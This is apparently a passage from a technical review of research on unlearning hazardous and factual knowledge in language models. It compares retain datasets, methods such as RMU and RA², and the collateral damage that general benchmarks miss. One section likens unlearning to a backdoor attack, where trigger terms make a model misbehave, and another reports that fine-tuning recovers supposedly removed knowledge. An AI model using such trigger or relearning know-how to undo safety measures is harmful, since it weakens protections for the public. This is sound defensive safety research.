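| Entity | Next-token | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| Syntactic | Next-token | 50% | 54% | 47% |
| Domain | KL | 62% | 59% | 64% |
| Entity | KL | 62% | 60% | 67% |
| Syntactic | KL | 54% | 54% | 58% |

Training on syntactic neighbours protected other syntactic neighbours best. Their relative drop in utility was smaller than the average under the other two retain sets, by 14.7 percentage points with next-token training and 7.35 with the KL loss. They still lost 47% and 58% of their utility, respectively.

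Syntactic retain data helped protect more than similarly worded examples. With the KL loss, it gave the best result on all three tests. With next-token training, it matched entity neighbours on the domain test and did slightly worse than them on the entity test. Domain neighbours were a poor choice even for protecting other domain neighbours.

The averages combine methods with very different results. With gradient ascent and next-token training, utility on the syntactic test was 0.54 after training on syntactic neighbours, 0.29 after entity neighbours and 0.24 after domain neighbours. With NPO, the corresponding scores were 0.37, 0.37 and 0.41, so syntactic retain data had no advantage over the other two types. The KL loss never beat next-token training on these averages, although it did on MUSE News, so that advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

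### SUITE: sixteen degrees of closeness

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests removing knowledge of particular events and episodes instead of whole people. Its dataset, SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each forget set contains 25 facts.

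Direct questions name the topic and ask for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. Reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic. Indirect questions do not name the topic and appear only in testing. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model does not reveal it in answer to any reworded version of these questions.

The retain questions cover meaning, wording and shared terms separately. Those for the Challenger disaster are as follows.

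| Group | Content | Share used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | The shuttle Challenger, apart from the disaster | Half |
| Tiers 1–10 | Related topics, from the Columbia disaster to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse | Half |
| Tiers 11–15 | More distant topics, such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the International Space Station | None |
| Syntactic | Questions of the same form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres | Half |
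| Lexical | Other uses of a term from the forget set, such as the depth of Challenger Deep | Half |
| General knowledge | Unrelated facts, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination | A third |

No retain question appears in both training and testing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ordered the tiers and humans corrected the order, so it may not match how the unlearned model organises the subjects. For example, the Chernobyl disaster is at tier 3 and the Apollo 11 mission is at tier 14.

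### Narrow and broad retain data

To test how much the training data matter, Peleg and colleagues built a narrower version, LKF\*, which imitates an earlier benchmark of lesser-known facts, LKF. It contains only direct forget questions and 125 retain questions from tiers 1 to 5. Its retain test rewords the training questions, so a high score can reflect training on those questions rather than retained knowledge. After NPO, accuracy on the reworded questions rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, while accuracy on new questions from the same tiers fell from 36.0% to 20.8%.

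They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on each dataset with several methods and tested every model on SUITE. Before unlearning, the model answered 51.1% of the retain questions correctly and revealed all 25 facts.

| Method | Retain accuracy after LKF\* | Retain accuracy after SUITE | Facts still known after LKF\* | Facts still known after SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 23.8% | 45.2% | 16% | 4% |
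| NPO | 40.8% | 39.8% | 96% | 12% |
| PDU | 39.5% | 46.8% | 92% | 36% |
| RMU | 46.9% | 49.8% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn | 45.7% | 49.1% | 12% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 47.1% | 50.5% | 4% | 0% |

PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn and its successor JensUn++ train the model to refuse forget questions and to keep its original predictions on retain questions.

Gradient difference gained most from the broader data. Its retain accuracy rose by 21.4 points, and it also forgot more, so the gain did not come from unlearning less. But Peleg and colleagues tuned each method separately on each dataset. For gradient difference on SUITE, they chose a learning rate ten times lower and gave the retain loss more weight, and both changes would reduce damage. With equal weights and twice that learning rate, gradient difference still kept 39.7% on SUITE, which suggests that the data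 account for much of the gain.

NPO's retain accuracy fell by one point, but the two NPO models are not comparable because the one trained on LKF\* had forgotten almost nothing. RMU kept most of its retain accuracy but failed to forget. After training on SUITE, it revealed every fact in response to at least one version of a question. It had learned to block only some forms of a question, and better retain data could not fix that.

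### How JensUn++ balances and pairs the data

JensUn++ pulls the model towards a fixed refusal, even when part of the true answer has already appeared in the text. Its retain loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence with an upper limit. Like the KL loss, it starts near zero, so the forget gradient would dominate early in training. JensUn++ multiplies the forget loss by

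$$\alpha = \frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\| + \epsilon}$$

where $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients of the retain and forget losses with respect to the model's raw token scores, and ε is a small constant. This keeps the two gradients at similar sizes as training proceeds.

The method also pairs each retain question with a forget question of the same form. The question about the shuttle's flight is paired with one about Usain Bolt's time in the 100 metres, so the model cannot learn to refuse every question that begins "How many seconds after". Peleg and colleagues used this pairing for the other methods too. Without it, a model trained with gradient difference still knew 40% of the facts it was meant to forget, instead of 4%, and its retain accuracy changed by only one point. With JensUn++, removing the pairing had no effect on forgetting but lowered retain accuracy from 50.5% to 48.0%.

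Peleg and colleagues also left out one group of retain questions at a time while keeping the amount of training constant. Retain accuracy fell to 48.5% without syntactic questions, 49.5% without lexical questions and 50.0% without general-knowledge questions.

This agrees with Chang and Lee on the value of syntactic examples, although the differences are small and may partly be noise. The syntactic test score fell by only 2 points, from 32% to 30%. Accuracy on tiers 1 to 10 fell more, from 34.4% to 30.8%, so the syntactic questions seem to have protected knowledge with no particular similarity in wording. Peleg and colleagues did not test leaving out the semantic tiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether wording or subject matter is more important.

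### The gap at tier 0

Peleg and colleagues then removed all four topics from three models, one after another or all at once. With JensUn++, removing the topics one after another left 3% of the facts in each model. Removing them all at once left 8% in Llama, none in Ministral and 10% in Qwen. The table shows retain accuracy, averaged over the topics, for all questions and for tier 0, which Salem lacks.

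| Model | Questions | Before unlearning | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | All | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tier 0 | 44.0% | 38.7% | 36.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | All | 53.1% | 50.1% | 51.3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | Tier 0 | 38.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | All | 52.0% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Tier 0 | 40.0% | 37.3% | 33.3% |

Joint unlearning gave better overall retain accuracy than sequential unlearning in all three models, but worse accuracy at tier 0. Ministral lost 16 points there, about two-fifths of its original accuracy, while its overall score fell by less than 2. A loss at tier 0 has little effect on the average because the tier is a small part of the test. For the Challenger topic, it has 25 of about 650 questions, a total inferred from the published averages. If Ministral's tier 0 accuracy fell to zero, its overall score would drop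 by less than 2 points.

The three topics have only 75 tier 0 questions in total, so Ministral's loss is 12 questions. A single model's result could be partly chance, but tier 0 accuracy fell in all six runs.

Other methods had the same difficulty. After sequential unlearning, gradient difference reduced Llama's tier 0 accuracy from 44.0% to 17.3%, and NPO reduced it to 24.0%. PDU reduced tier 0 accuracy by only about 1 point in the joint run on Llama, but the model retained 62% of the facts targeted for unlearning.

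Training on tier 0 questions helps. In the Challenger experiment, the model answered 44% of the tier 0 test questions before unlearning. After unlearning with JensUn++, it answered 36% when trained on SUITE but none when trained on LKF\*, which has no tier 0 examples. Some errors remain on facts close to the forgotten topic. After the sequential run, the model refused to name the material that covered the shuttle's nose cap, a fact about the same vehicle but not about its destruction.

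### Why the two studies disagree

Chang and Lee found the most damage in similarly worded questions, while Peleg and colleagues found the largest remaining loss in the closest subject matter. They tested different things, which may explain most of the disagreement.

Chang and Lee had the model forget everything about each target person, such as Rowling, which left no other facts about that person to keep. Their tests therefore had no equivalent of tier 0. The closest subjects they tested were other people, who correspond to tier 1 or beyond in SUITE, so they compared wording only with moderately close subject matter.

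The two studies also measured damage at different stages. Chang and Lee's ranking comes from runs without retain data, whereas the gap at tier 0 remained after training on SUITE, which includes syntactic examples. In the sequential JensUn++ runs, accuracy on syntactic questions did not change in Llama or Ministral and fell by 2 points in Qwen. The retain data had mostly prevented the damage to syntactic knowledge, but not the loss at tier 0.

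The models trained on LKF\* allow a fairer comparison because their retain data contained no tier 0 questions, no syntactic or lexical questions, and nothing beyond tier 5. The next table applies Chang and Lee's formula to those models' accuracy on the Challenger tests.

| Method | Tier 0 | Tiers 6–15 | Syntactic | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 100% | 61% | 83% | 40% |
| NPO | 64% | 20% | 28% | 17% |
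| PDU | 73% | 29% | 44% | 9% |
| RMU | 100% | 6% | 6% | 20% |
| JensUn | 100% | 9% | 33% | 9% |
| JensUn++ | 100% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Tier 0 lost the most with every method. Syntactic questions lost more than tiers 6 to 15 with four of the six methods, about the same with RMU, and less with JensUn++. This roughly reproduces Chang and Lee's result for more distant subjects. On this evidence, the two findings are compatible, because knowledge about the same entity is damaged most, and shared wording often matters more than a looser similarity of subject.

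Part of the tier 0 loss might come from the name "Challenger", which appears in LKF\*'s forget questions but not in its retain questions. The lexical questions test this by using the same word in unrelated contexts. The loss on them was between 0% and 40%, far less than on tier 0, so the shared name cannot explain most of the damage.

It did cause some odd failures. After training on LKF\*, RMU produced gibberish for all ten test questions containing "Challenger", including one about the Dodge car. With a lowercase "challenger", it gave plausible answers, though many were wrong. JensUn inserted "No", the start of its trained refusal, into six of its ten answers. (Such questions differ from forget-adjacent questions, whose context mentions the removed domain itself.)

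The scoring also differed. Chang and Lee averaged four continuous scores over questions that the original model could answer. Peleg and colleagues used a language model to judge each answer right or wrong, and included many questions that the original model could not answer. If a model assigns slightly less probability to a correct answer but still gives it, Chang and Lee's utility score falls while accuracy on SUITE stays the same.

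### From facts to domains

Both studies used small factual targets, so applying their results to a whole domain is an inference. Chang and Lee's forget set had 150 questions about ten people, and even the joint version of SUITE removes only 100 facts. Chang and Lee also say they did not explore hazardous knowledge.

The result on wording seems less likely than the other to carry over unchanged. Both studies used forget sets of short questions that repeated the same forms many times. The WMDP forget sets contain scientific papers and passages from GitHub, which are not written as questions. The closest equivalent to a syntactic neighbour might be a harmless paper with the same structure and stock phrases, but neither study tested that.

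The effect of subject matter has more direct support. *RippleBench* (2025) tested models after unlearning on WMDP's biology topics, using questions at increasing distances in meaning from the target. Accuracy was lowest near the target and recovered with distance for nearly all methods. Peleg and colleagues object that the benchmark does not clearly separate what the model should forget from what it should keep, so some of the nearby loss may have been intended.

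In RippleBench, accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on differently worded questions about the same topics. This may mean that wording matters within a domain, but the original questions may also be closer to the hazardous content.

A clearer test would use whole domains as targets and fix the boundary in advance. *PreUnlearn* (2026) comes close. It changes the domain to forget while keeping the model and unlearning method the same, and measures losses separately on the forget set, on related passages held out of training and on passages from other domains. Adding harmless passages that match the forget set in style but not in subject would show whether syntactic neighbours still matter at that scale.

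## Damage that general benchmarks miss

In SUITE, a large loss at tier 0 barely changed the overall score, and an average over a general benchmark can hide local damage in the same way. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points in two of MMLU's 57 subjects and changes nothing in the other 55. If every subject has equal weight, the average falls by

$$\frac{2 \times 30}{57} \approx 1.05 \text{ points}$$

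Something close to this happened in the original WMDP experiments. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reprints the subject scores. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, about chance level, and from 65.0% to 45.0% in computer security. It fell by 4.9 points in college biology and by 1 point in college computer science. The overall score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. With equal weights, these four subjects would lower the average by 0.92 points, so they could account for nearly all of the drop.

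Some of the loss in virology may be intended, since the target includes dangerous knowledge about viruses. Thaker and colleagues object that the benchmark leaves this unclear. A developer who looked only at the average score would not know to ask whether the loss was intended.

### Knowledge holes

Subject scores can reveal damage only in subjects the benchmark covers. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) instead generated new questions to search for failures. They define a knowledge hole as a well-formed question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set does not contain the answer.

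Ko and colleagues first looked for damage close to the forget set. They used what they call adjacent questions, which are harmless questions that a language model wrote around keywords from forget examples. For instance, a forget example about a dangerous mixture might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in a kitchen.

They then looked further away, for what they call latent questions. They started from the adjacent questions and a second group based on the retain data. With WikiText as the retain data, a language model wrote this second group from keywords in 400 entries. With TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they used its questions directly. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-2-7B to turn these starting questions into ones that the unlearned model would fail. A judge model gave invalid questions 0 points and valid questions more points for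 worse answers, up to 10 for gibberish. The training also rewarded variety, so that the search would not settle on one successful question.

Ko and colleagues kept the questions that earned 10 points. GPT-4o mini removed invalid questions and any whose answer the forget set might support, and another filter removed near-duplicates. The table shows how often each unlearned model's answers got the lowest score, 1 out of 10. The original models got that score on none of the adjacent questions and at most 1% of the latent ones.

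| Method | Forget set | Adjacent failures | Latent failures | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 50 harmful examples | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with KL loss | 50 harmful examples | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO with next-token loss | 50 harmful examples | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | WMDP biology | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

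LLMU is gradient difference with an extra loss that trains the model to give irrelevant answers to forget prompts. The 50 examples for the first three methods cover subjects such as drug abuse and weapons. Only the RMU row is about removing a whole domain.

The latent rates mostly measure how reliably failures recur, because the search kept only questions that the unlearned model had already failed. RMU's 98.7%, measured on a final set of 75 questions, is therefore not the share of harmless questions it gets wrong. The adjacent rates are more informative because those questions were chosen independently of the unlearned model. But RMU's adjacent rate comes from the 105 questions left after filtering an initial 1,000, all built around words from the forget text.

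The subjects of the failures differed too. RMU's latent questions were mostly about viruses, vaccines and diagnostics, and one of the failures was a general question about how virology relates to medicine and other sciences. For the other three methods, the search also found failures in cooking, folklore and entertainment. This might mean that domain-wide unlearning causes damage close to the domain, but the method, model, forget set and retain data all differed between RMU and the other three. RMU had WikiText as retain data, while the others had only 817 TruthfulQA questions.

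Much of the adjacent damage came late in training. After 600 steps, the LLMU model still gave harmful answers to 4% of the forget prompts and failed 0.6% of the adjacent questions. After 740 steps, it gave no harmful answers but failed 38.5% of the adjacent questions. Ko and colleagues trained the first three methods until no harmful answers remained, which explains part of their results. The MT-Bench score did fall over the same steps, from 6.3 to 5.1, so general benchmarks differ in what they miss.

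In another experiment, all of the model's weights were updated with LLMU at a lower learning rate. Across three runs, the adjacent failure rate was 21% to 24%, depending on the judge model, while the MT-Bench score barely changed. The adjacent scores varied widely from run to run.

### Adding the holes to the retain data

To fix these failures, Ko and colleagues first fine-tuned the unlearned LLMU model on the questions that the search had found, with no forget loss. The adjacent failures disappeared, but the model again gave harmful answers to 10% of the forget prompts with next-token training and to 90% with a KL loss. A new search also found new failures.

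They then put the questions into the retain data and reran the unlearning from the original model. The retain set stayed at 817 examples, now with 600 latent questions, 100 adjacent questions and 117 from TruthfulQA. They repeated this for three rounds, with newly found latent questions each time.

| Retain data | Adjacent failures | Failures on newly found latent questions |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 38.5% | 89.4% |
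| Round 1 | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| Round 2 | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| Round 3 | 27.6% | 91.7% |

No harmful answers remained in any round, but the failure rate on adjacent questions varied widely, even though the retain data included the same 100 adjacent questions each time. Those questions also came from the test set, so the good result in round 1 partly reflects training on them. Including latent questions in the training data did not fully protect them either. In round 1, 62% of the included latent questions still scored below 2, compared with 90% before.

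Ko and colleagues conclude that repairing some holes opens others. The adjacent results in round 2 support that. The last column is weaker evidence because each search again kept only failures, so it would stay high as long as there were holes to find, even if there were far fewer. The experiment also replaced one narrow retain set with another of the same size, so it does not show the effect of adding the found questions to a large, varied retain set.

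### Target terms in harmless questions

Other tests keep the question the same but change the text around it. In 2024, Thaker and colleagues took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget text, leaving the correct answer unchanged. They excluded questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT" because the new option might have been correct.

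The original Zephyr-7B model generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because the strange option was easy to rule out. The RMU model lost about 28 points overall and fell to near-random accuracy. RMU-LAT, which adds adversarial training on the model's hidden states and is meant to make the removed knowledge harder to recover, did worse than random in every subject group tested.

Later papers also found losses, but smaller ones, with the same kind of test and the same base model. RMU scored 47.3% in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) and averaged 52.6% over ten runs in *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The size of the loss seems to depend on how RMU was trained. For example, Dang and colleagues found that accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as they lengthened the random vector that RMU sets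 as the target for forget text.

A prompt can also require both forgotten and retained knowledge. Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. A model retrained without the forget set invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse forget questions tended to refuse the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions, also lost much of its accuracy on the retained author. Gradient ascent scored about the same with and without the forget question, but its score was lower to begin with. These forget sets are small, but any method that treats a whole prompt as either "forget" or "retain" will mishandle a mixed one, whatever the size of the forget set. Several of the same researchers later built *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark with overlapping forget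 and retain material, which includes such combined queries.

Ling and colleagues apply the same idea to domain-wide unlearning. A forget-adjacent question is a harmless question in a context that mentions the removed domain, and they use three kinds:

| Test | Change to a harmless MMLU question |
|---|---|
| Swapped option | A term from the forget domain replaces one wrong answer |
| WMDP item first | A complete WMDP question and its answer come before it |
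| Biosecurity label | A short label such as "biosecurity risk" comes before it |

On ordinary MMLU questions, RMU scored 1.6 points lower than the original model. The gap between the two models on the same test grew with the amount of forget-related text, to 2.9 points with the label, 8.5 points with the swapped option and 26.4 points after a WMDP item.

Unlearning can make a model perform badly right after a question about weapons, which a developer might not mind, but much milder contexts can also cause failures. In one example, Ling and colleagues asked which pigment makes plants green, after a preface saying that the prompt was part of a biosecurity review and needed no operational instructions. The RMU and RMU-LAT models answered correctly without the preface but produced gibberish with it.

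### Target terms as triggers

Dang and colleagues explain these failures by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker alters training data so that a particular word or pattern makes the model misbehave. In RMU, the forget text serves as the altered data, and training teaches the model to produce the random vector whenever it reads that text. The simplest way to learn this may be to respond to characteristic terms regardless of context, in which case those terms would also trigger the random vector in harmless questions.

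The retain loss should discourage this, but only if the retain data contain the same terms in harmless contexts. The retain data in the swap test could not have contained the virus's name, because WikiText dates from 2016 and the virus was named in 2020.

In their mathematical analysis, Dang and colleagues assume that a forget term adds small, normally distributed noise to the hidden state of a harmless question. If the noise has variance η in every direction, the change in the model's output is approximately

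$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta J^\top J)$$

where J describes how strongly the output responds to changes in the hidden state. More noise therefore means less predictable answers. This agrees with their finding about longer random vectors, but it doesn't test the trigger explanation directly. A trigger would be expected to push hidden states in a consistent direction, whereas the analysis assumes noise that averages to zero.

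Their remedy, random noise augmentation, changes the retain loss so that the model learns to match slightly noisy versions of the original hidden states:

$$L_{\text{noise}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\, \big\| h_\ell(x;\theta) - \big(h_\ell(x;\theta_0) + \delta\big) \big\|_2^2, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I)$$

Here ν sets the size of the noise. For methods that compare predictions, such as NPO with a KL loss, Dang and colleagues add the noise inside the frozen original model and use the resulting predictions as the target.

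They argue that the noise makes the model less sensitive to disturbances such as a forget term, but it is less clear why this would happen with a squared loss. Because δ averages to zero and doesn't depend on the weights, the loss above equals the ordinary one plus a constant. The average gradient is therefore the same as without noise, so any benefit must come from the random variation between training steps.

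The results are better than the theory might suggest. All scores in this table are for Zephyr-7B, which started at 54.4% on WMDP, 58.4% on MMLU and 59.8% on the swap test. MSE is a retain loss based on the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

| Method | WMDP, plain | WMDP, with noise | MMLU, plain | MMLU, with noise | Swap test, plain | Swap test, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
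| RMU | 28.2% | 29.8% | 56.8% | 56.9% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.4% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO with KL | 27.2% | 27.7% | 55.8% | 55.5% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| NPO with MSE | 26.2% | 28.8% | 56.2% | 56.7% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| DPO with MSE | 25.9% | 29.2% | 53.5% | 53.0% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

Adaptive RMU adjusts the length of the random vector to each forget example. Every method's swap score improved, by 3 to 31 points, while MMLU scores hardly changed. MMLU would not have revealed the original problem either, since NPO with a KL loss scored only one point below RMU on MMLU but almost 18 points below it on the swap test.

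WMDP accuracy rose a little in every row, so the models trained with noise also forgot slightly less. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on samples from the forget set, those trained with noise recovered the removed knowledge faster than the others. Fine-tuning on cybersecurity samples alone also restored accuracy in biology, which supports their view that unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it. For hazardous knowledge, the remedy therefore makes a model more reliable for ordinary users but less protected against someone who can retrain it.

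### RA²: moving forget text towards retain text

Ling and colleagues suspect that later layers cannot process the random hidden states that RMU produces, so the model also fails on harmless questions that trigger them. Their method, Retain-Anchored Attraction (RA²), instead moves the hidden states of forget text towards those that retain text already produces. They apply it to Zephyr-7B.

1. The frozen model reads retain text from WikiText, and the method collects the hidden state of each token at layer 7 until it has at least 5,000.
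2. It selects 5,000 of these as anchors, each time taking the state farthest from those already chosen, so that the anchors cover as much of the space as possible.
3. For 100 warm-up steps, it reads more retain text and moves each anchor slightly towards the average of the retain states near it.
4. Unlearning then begins. For every token of forget text, the method finds the three anchors closest in direction to the token's hidden state and trains the model to turn the state towards them.
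5. At layer 8, a retain loss keeps the hidden states for retain text close to the original model's.
6. Each new batch of retain text updates the anchors again. The finished model doesn't need them.

The forget loss for a token with hidden state u is

$$L_{\text{attract}}(u) = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \alpha_j \big(1 - \cos(u, r_j)\big), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{-(1 - \cos(u, r_j))/\tau}}{\sum_{i \in N(u)} e^{-(1 - \cos(u, r_i))/\tau}}$$

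where N(u) contains the three nearest anchors, $r_j$ is an anchor and τ controls how strongly the nearest one dominates. Ling and colleagues set τ to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. If the three distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, the weights are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The destination is then close to a plain average of three pieces of ordinary text, and the details that distinguished the hazardous passage are lost.

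The next table gives averages over ten runs on Zephyr-7B. Lower is better for the two WMDP columns and higher is better for the rest.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Swapped option | WMDP item first | Biosecurity label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% | 53.1% |
| Gradient difference | 27.6% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 47.3% | 27.1% | 41.1% |
| JensUn | 25.5% | 26.7% | 24.0% | 23.2% | 24.1% | 31.5% |
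| RMU | 28.6% | 26.6% | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% | 50.2% |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 28.7% | 57.5% | 46.7% | 24.5% | 42.3% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 29.2% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 42.2% | 56.7% |

RMU and RA² are practically tied on MMLU. After a WMDP item, RMU is only slightly above chance, while RA² scores 12.7 points higher. That is far more than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.0 points for RMU and 0.6 for RA². But RA² still loses almost 14 points on this test, so it prevents only about half of RMU's damage. RMU-LAT has the best MMLU score of any unlearned model in the table and one of the worst scores after a WMDP item. (Its published error bars match JensUn's in seven of eight columns, which looks like a copying error.)

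JensUn's good results on a small forget set may not carry over to a larger one. When Peleg and colleagues used it to remove 25 facts, the model kept nearly all its retain accuracy, but in Ling and colleagues' test, MMLU accuracy fell to chance. Ling and colleagues also chose their own settings and trained on different kinds of text, so the size of the forget set may not be the only reason for the drop.

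On the larger Qwen3-8B, RA² reduced scores less than RMU did. On ordinary questions, the score fell from 72.9% to 66.6% with RA² and 57.3% with RMU. On questions after a WMDP item, it fell from 73.0% to 50.6% with RA² and 44.5% with RMU. On MUSE Books, however, RA² scored 55.4 on retained knowledge, above RMU's 53.2 but below RMU-LAT's 56.8.

The clearest evidence that direction matters comes from reversing it. When Ling and colleagues pushed forget states away from the anchors with the same strength, WMDP biology accuracy barely changed (29.5% against 29.3%) and MMLU rose slightly (57.1% against 56.6%), but accuracy after a WMDP item fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Across ten intermediate angles, MMLU stayed between 56.7% and 57.3%, while accuracy after a WMDP item varied from 23.5% to 44.6%. A developer who tuned the method on MMLU would have had no reason to prefer one direction over another.

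Part of RA²'s lead over RMU may come from forgetting slightly less. When Ling and colleagues strengthened RA²'s forget loss by a third, its average WMDP accuracy fell from 30.6% to 28.1%, close to RMU's 27.6%. Its accuracy after a WMDP item fell from 44.6% to 32.6%, only 3 points above RMU's. But another run at the default strength reached 28.3% on WMDP and still scored 43.0% after a WMDP item, so we can't tell from single runs how much of the lead would remain if both methods forgot equally.

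RA² also depends on how finely the anchors represent the retain text. Reducing the number of anchors from 5,000 to 512 lowered accuracy after a WMDP item from 43.0% to 37.7% but did not change MMLU. All of the anchors came from WikiText, a general corpus, so these gains did not require any harmless biology or cybersecurity text in the retain data.

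## Generic text as retain data

WikiText became the usual retain corpus for domain-wide unlearning after Li and colleagues used it with WMDP in 2024. They paired it with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which later papers still use as a standard comparison, so much of the evidence on generic retain data comes from using the two together.

### How RMU works

RMU acts on the hidden states at one layer of the network, ℓ. Its forget loss is

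$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\, \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \big\| h_\ell(t;\theta) - c\,u \big\|_2^2$$

where t runs over the |x| tokens of a forget passage, u is a random vector of length 1, and c sets the length of the target. Training has five steps.

1. Draw u once, with no negative entries, and keep it for the whole run.
2. Read a batch of forget text and measure how far each token's hidden state at layer ℓ lies from c times u.
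3. Read a batch of WikiText and compute the hidden-state retain loss at the same layer.
4. Multiply the retain loss by α, add it to the forget loss, and update the feed-forward weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ.
5. Repeat for a few hundred updates, alternating between biology and cybersecurity.

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used layer 7, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. This α keeps the model very close to its original behaviour on WikiText. If a forget token's hidden state starts with a much smaller norm than the target, its forget loss starts near 6.5², or about 42. A squared shift of only 0.035 in the WikiText hidden states adds the same amount to the total loss.

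After further tests, Li and colleagues dropped the direction representing a novice that they had used in the first version of their method. A random direction worked as well, because forgetting depended on increasing the norm of the hidden states, which left the later layers unable to process them.

That direction has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a close variant that adds the random vector to the original hidden state. Zephyr's WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5% with one fixed vector, but only to 53.1% with a new vector at every step, because the updates then pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out.

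### Why Li and colleagues chose WikiText

Li and colleagues had also built retain sets for the two subjects. For biology, they sampled PubMed papers from across the field, leaving out the forget papers and any that matched keywords for the hazardous topics. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for passages on data structures, databases, computer architecture, operating systems, web development and systems programming.

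They released both corpora but did not train on either. They write that RMU performed better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge", but they give no scores for this comparison.

"Relearn" is an odd word for what RMU's retain loss could do, since the loss includes no next-token training and only keeps hidden states close to the original model's. A conflict between the two losses is a more likely explanation. A harmless paper on viruses shares many terms with a hazardous one, so training can't easily change the hidden states for one and preserve them for the other. In the linear example with three weights, this corresponds to the case where little of the forget vector lies outside the span of the retain vectors. If the losses do conflict, the remedy might be to choose the biology text more carefully or use a smaller α,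 rather than remove all biology text.

Li and colleagues also attribute RMU's lack of precision partly to using WikiText as the retain set, which they say leaves RMU unable to separate exactly what to remove from what to keep. They encourage other researchers to use the subject-specific corpora, even though RMU performed worse with them.

### Scores in nearby subjects

The table shows accuracy before and after RMU for the three models they tested. The last four rows are MMLU subjects.

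| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2% | 75.3 → 30.7% | 74.8 → 34.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2% | 49.7 → 29.0% | 52.0 → 30.8% |
| MMLU overall | 58.1 → 57.1% | 72.6 → 70.6% | 68.2 → 67.1% |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2% | 88.9 → 84.0% | 82.6 → 81.3% |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9% | 57.2 → 22.3% | 50.0 → 34.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0% | 63.0 → 57.0% | 64.0 → 67.0% |
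| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0% | 84.0 → 46.0% | 80.0 → 58.0% |

Scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set, fell by 16 to 38 points in every model, while scores in the two college subjects fell by at most 6. Yi-34B started with the highest scores in both of the closest subjects and dropped 35 points in virology and 38 in computer security, but its overall score fell by only 2. The computing scores are all whole numbers, which suggests 100 questions per subject, so Mixtral's 3-point gain in college computer science could easily be chance.

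Li and colleagues treat these losses as a fault and write that RMU removes introductory knowledge of both subjects. Ko and colleagues also used WikiText with RMU and found knowledge holes in the same area, on vaccines and diagnostics.

WikiText seems to have been enough to preserve knowledge further from the target. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the downsides. Accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions stayed at 45.8% in Zephyr and fell by 3.2 points in Yi and 0.5 in Mixtral.

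They also measured the length of Yi's hidden states on the biology and programming corpora that they had left out of training. The length stayed close to its original value on these corpora but rose sharply on forget text after about 200 steps. So using WikiText as retain data also protected ordinary technical text. But the keyword filter had removed the biology papers closest to the hazardous topics, so this measurement probably missed most of the virology that the model lost. It would also miss any change in the direction of the hidden states that left their length the same.

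Three smaller experiments on Zephyr show how much the damage varies between fields. Li and colleagues used textbook passages on physics, law and economics as forget sets, and each time tested the model on a closely related subject. They mention no other retain corpus for these runs, so they presumably used WikiText again.

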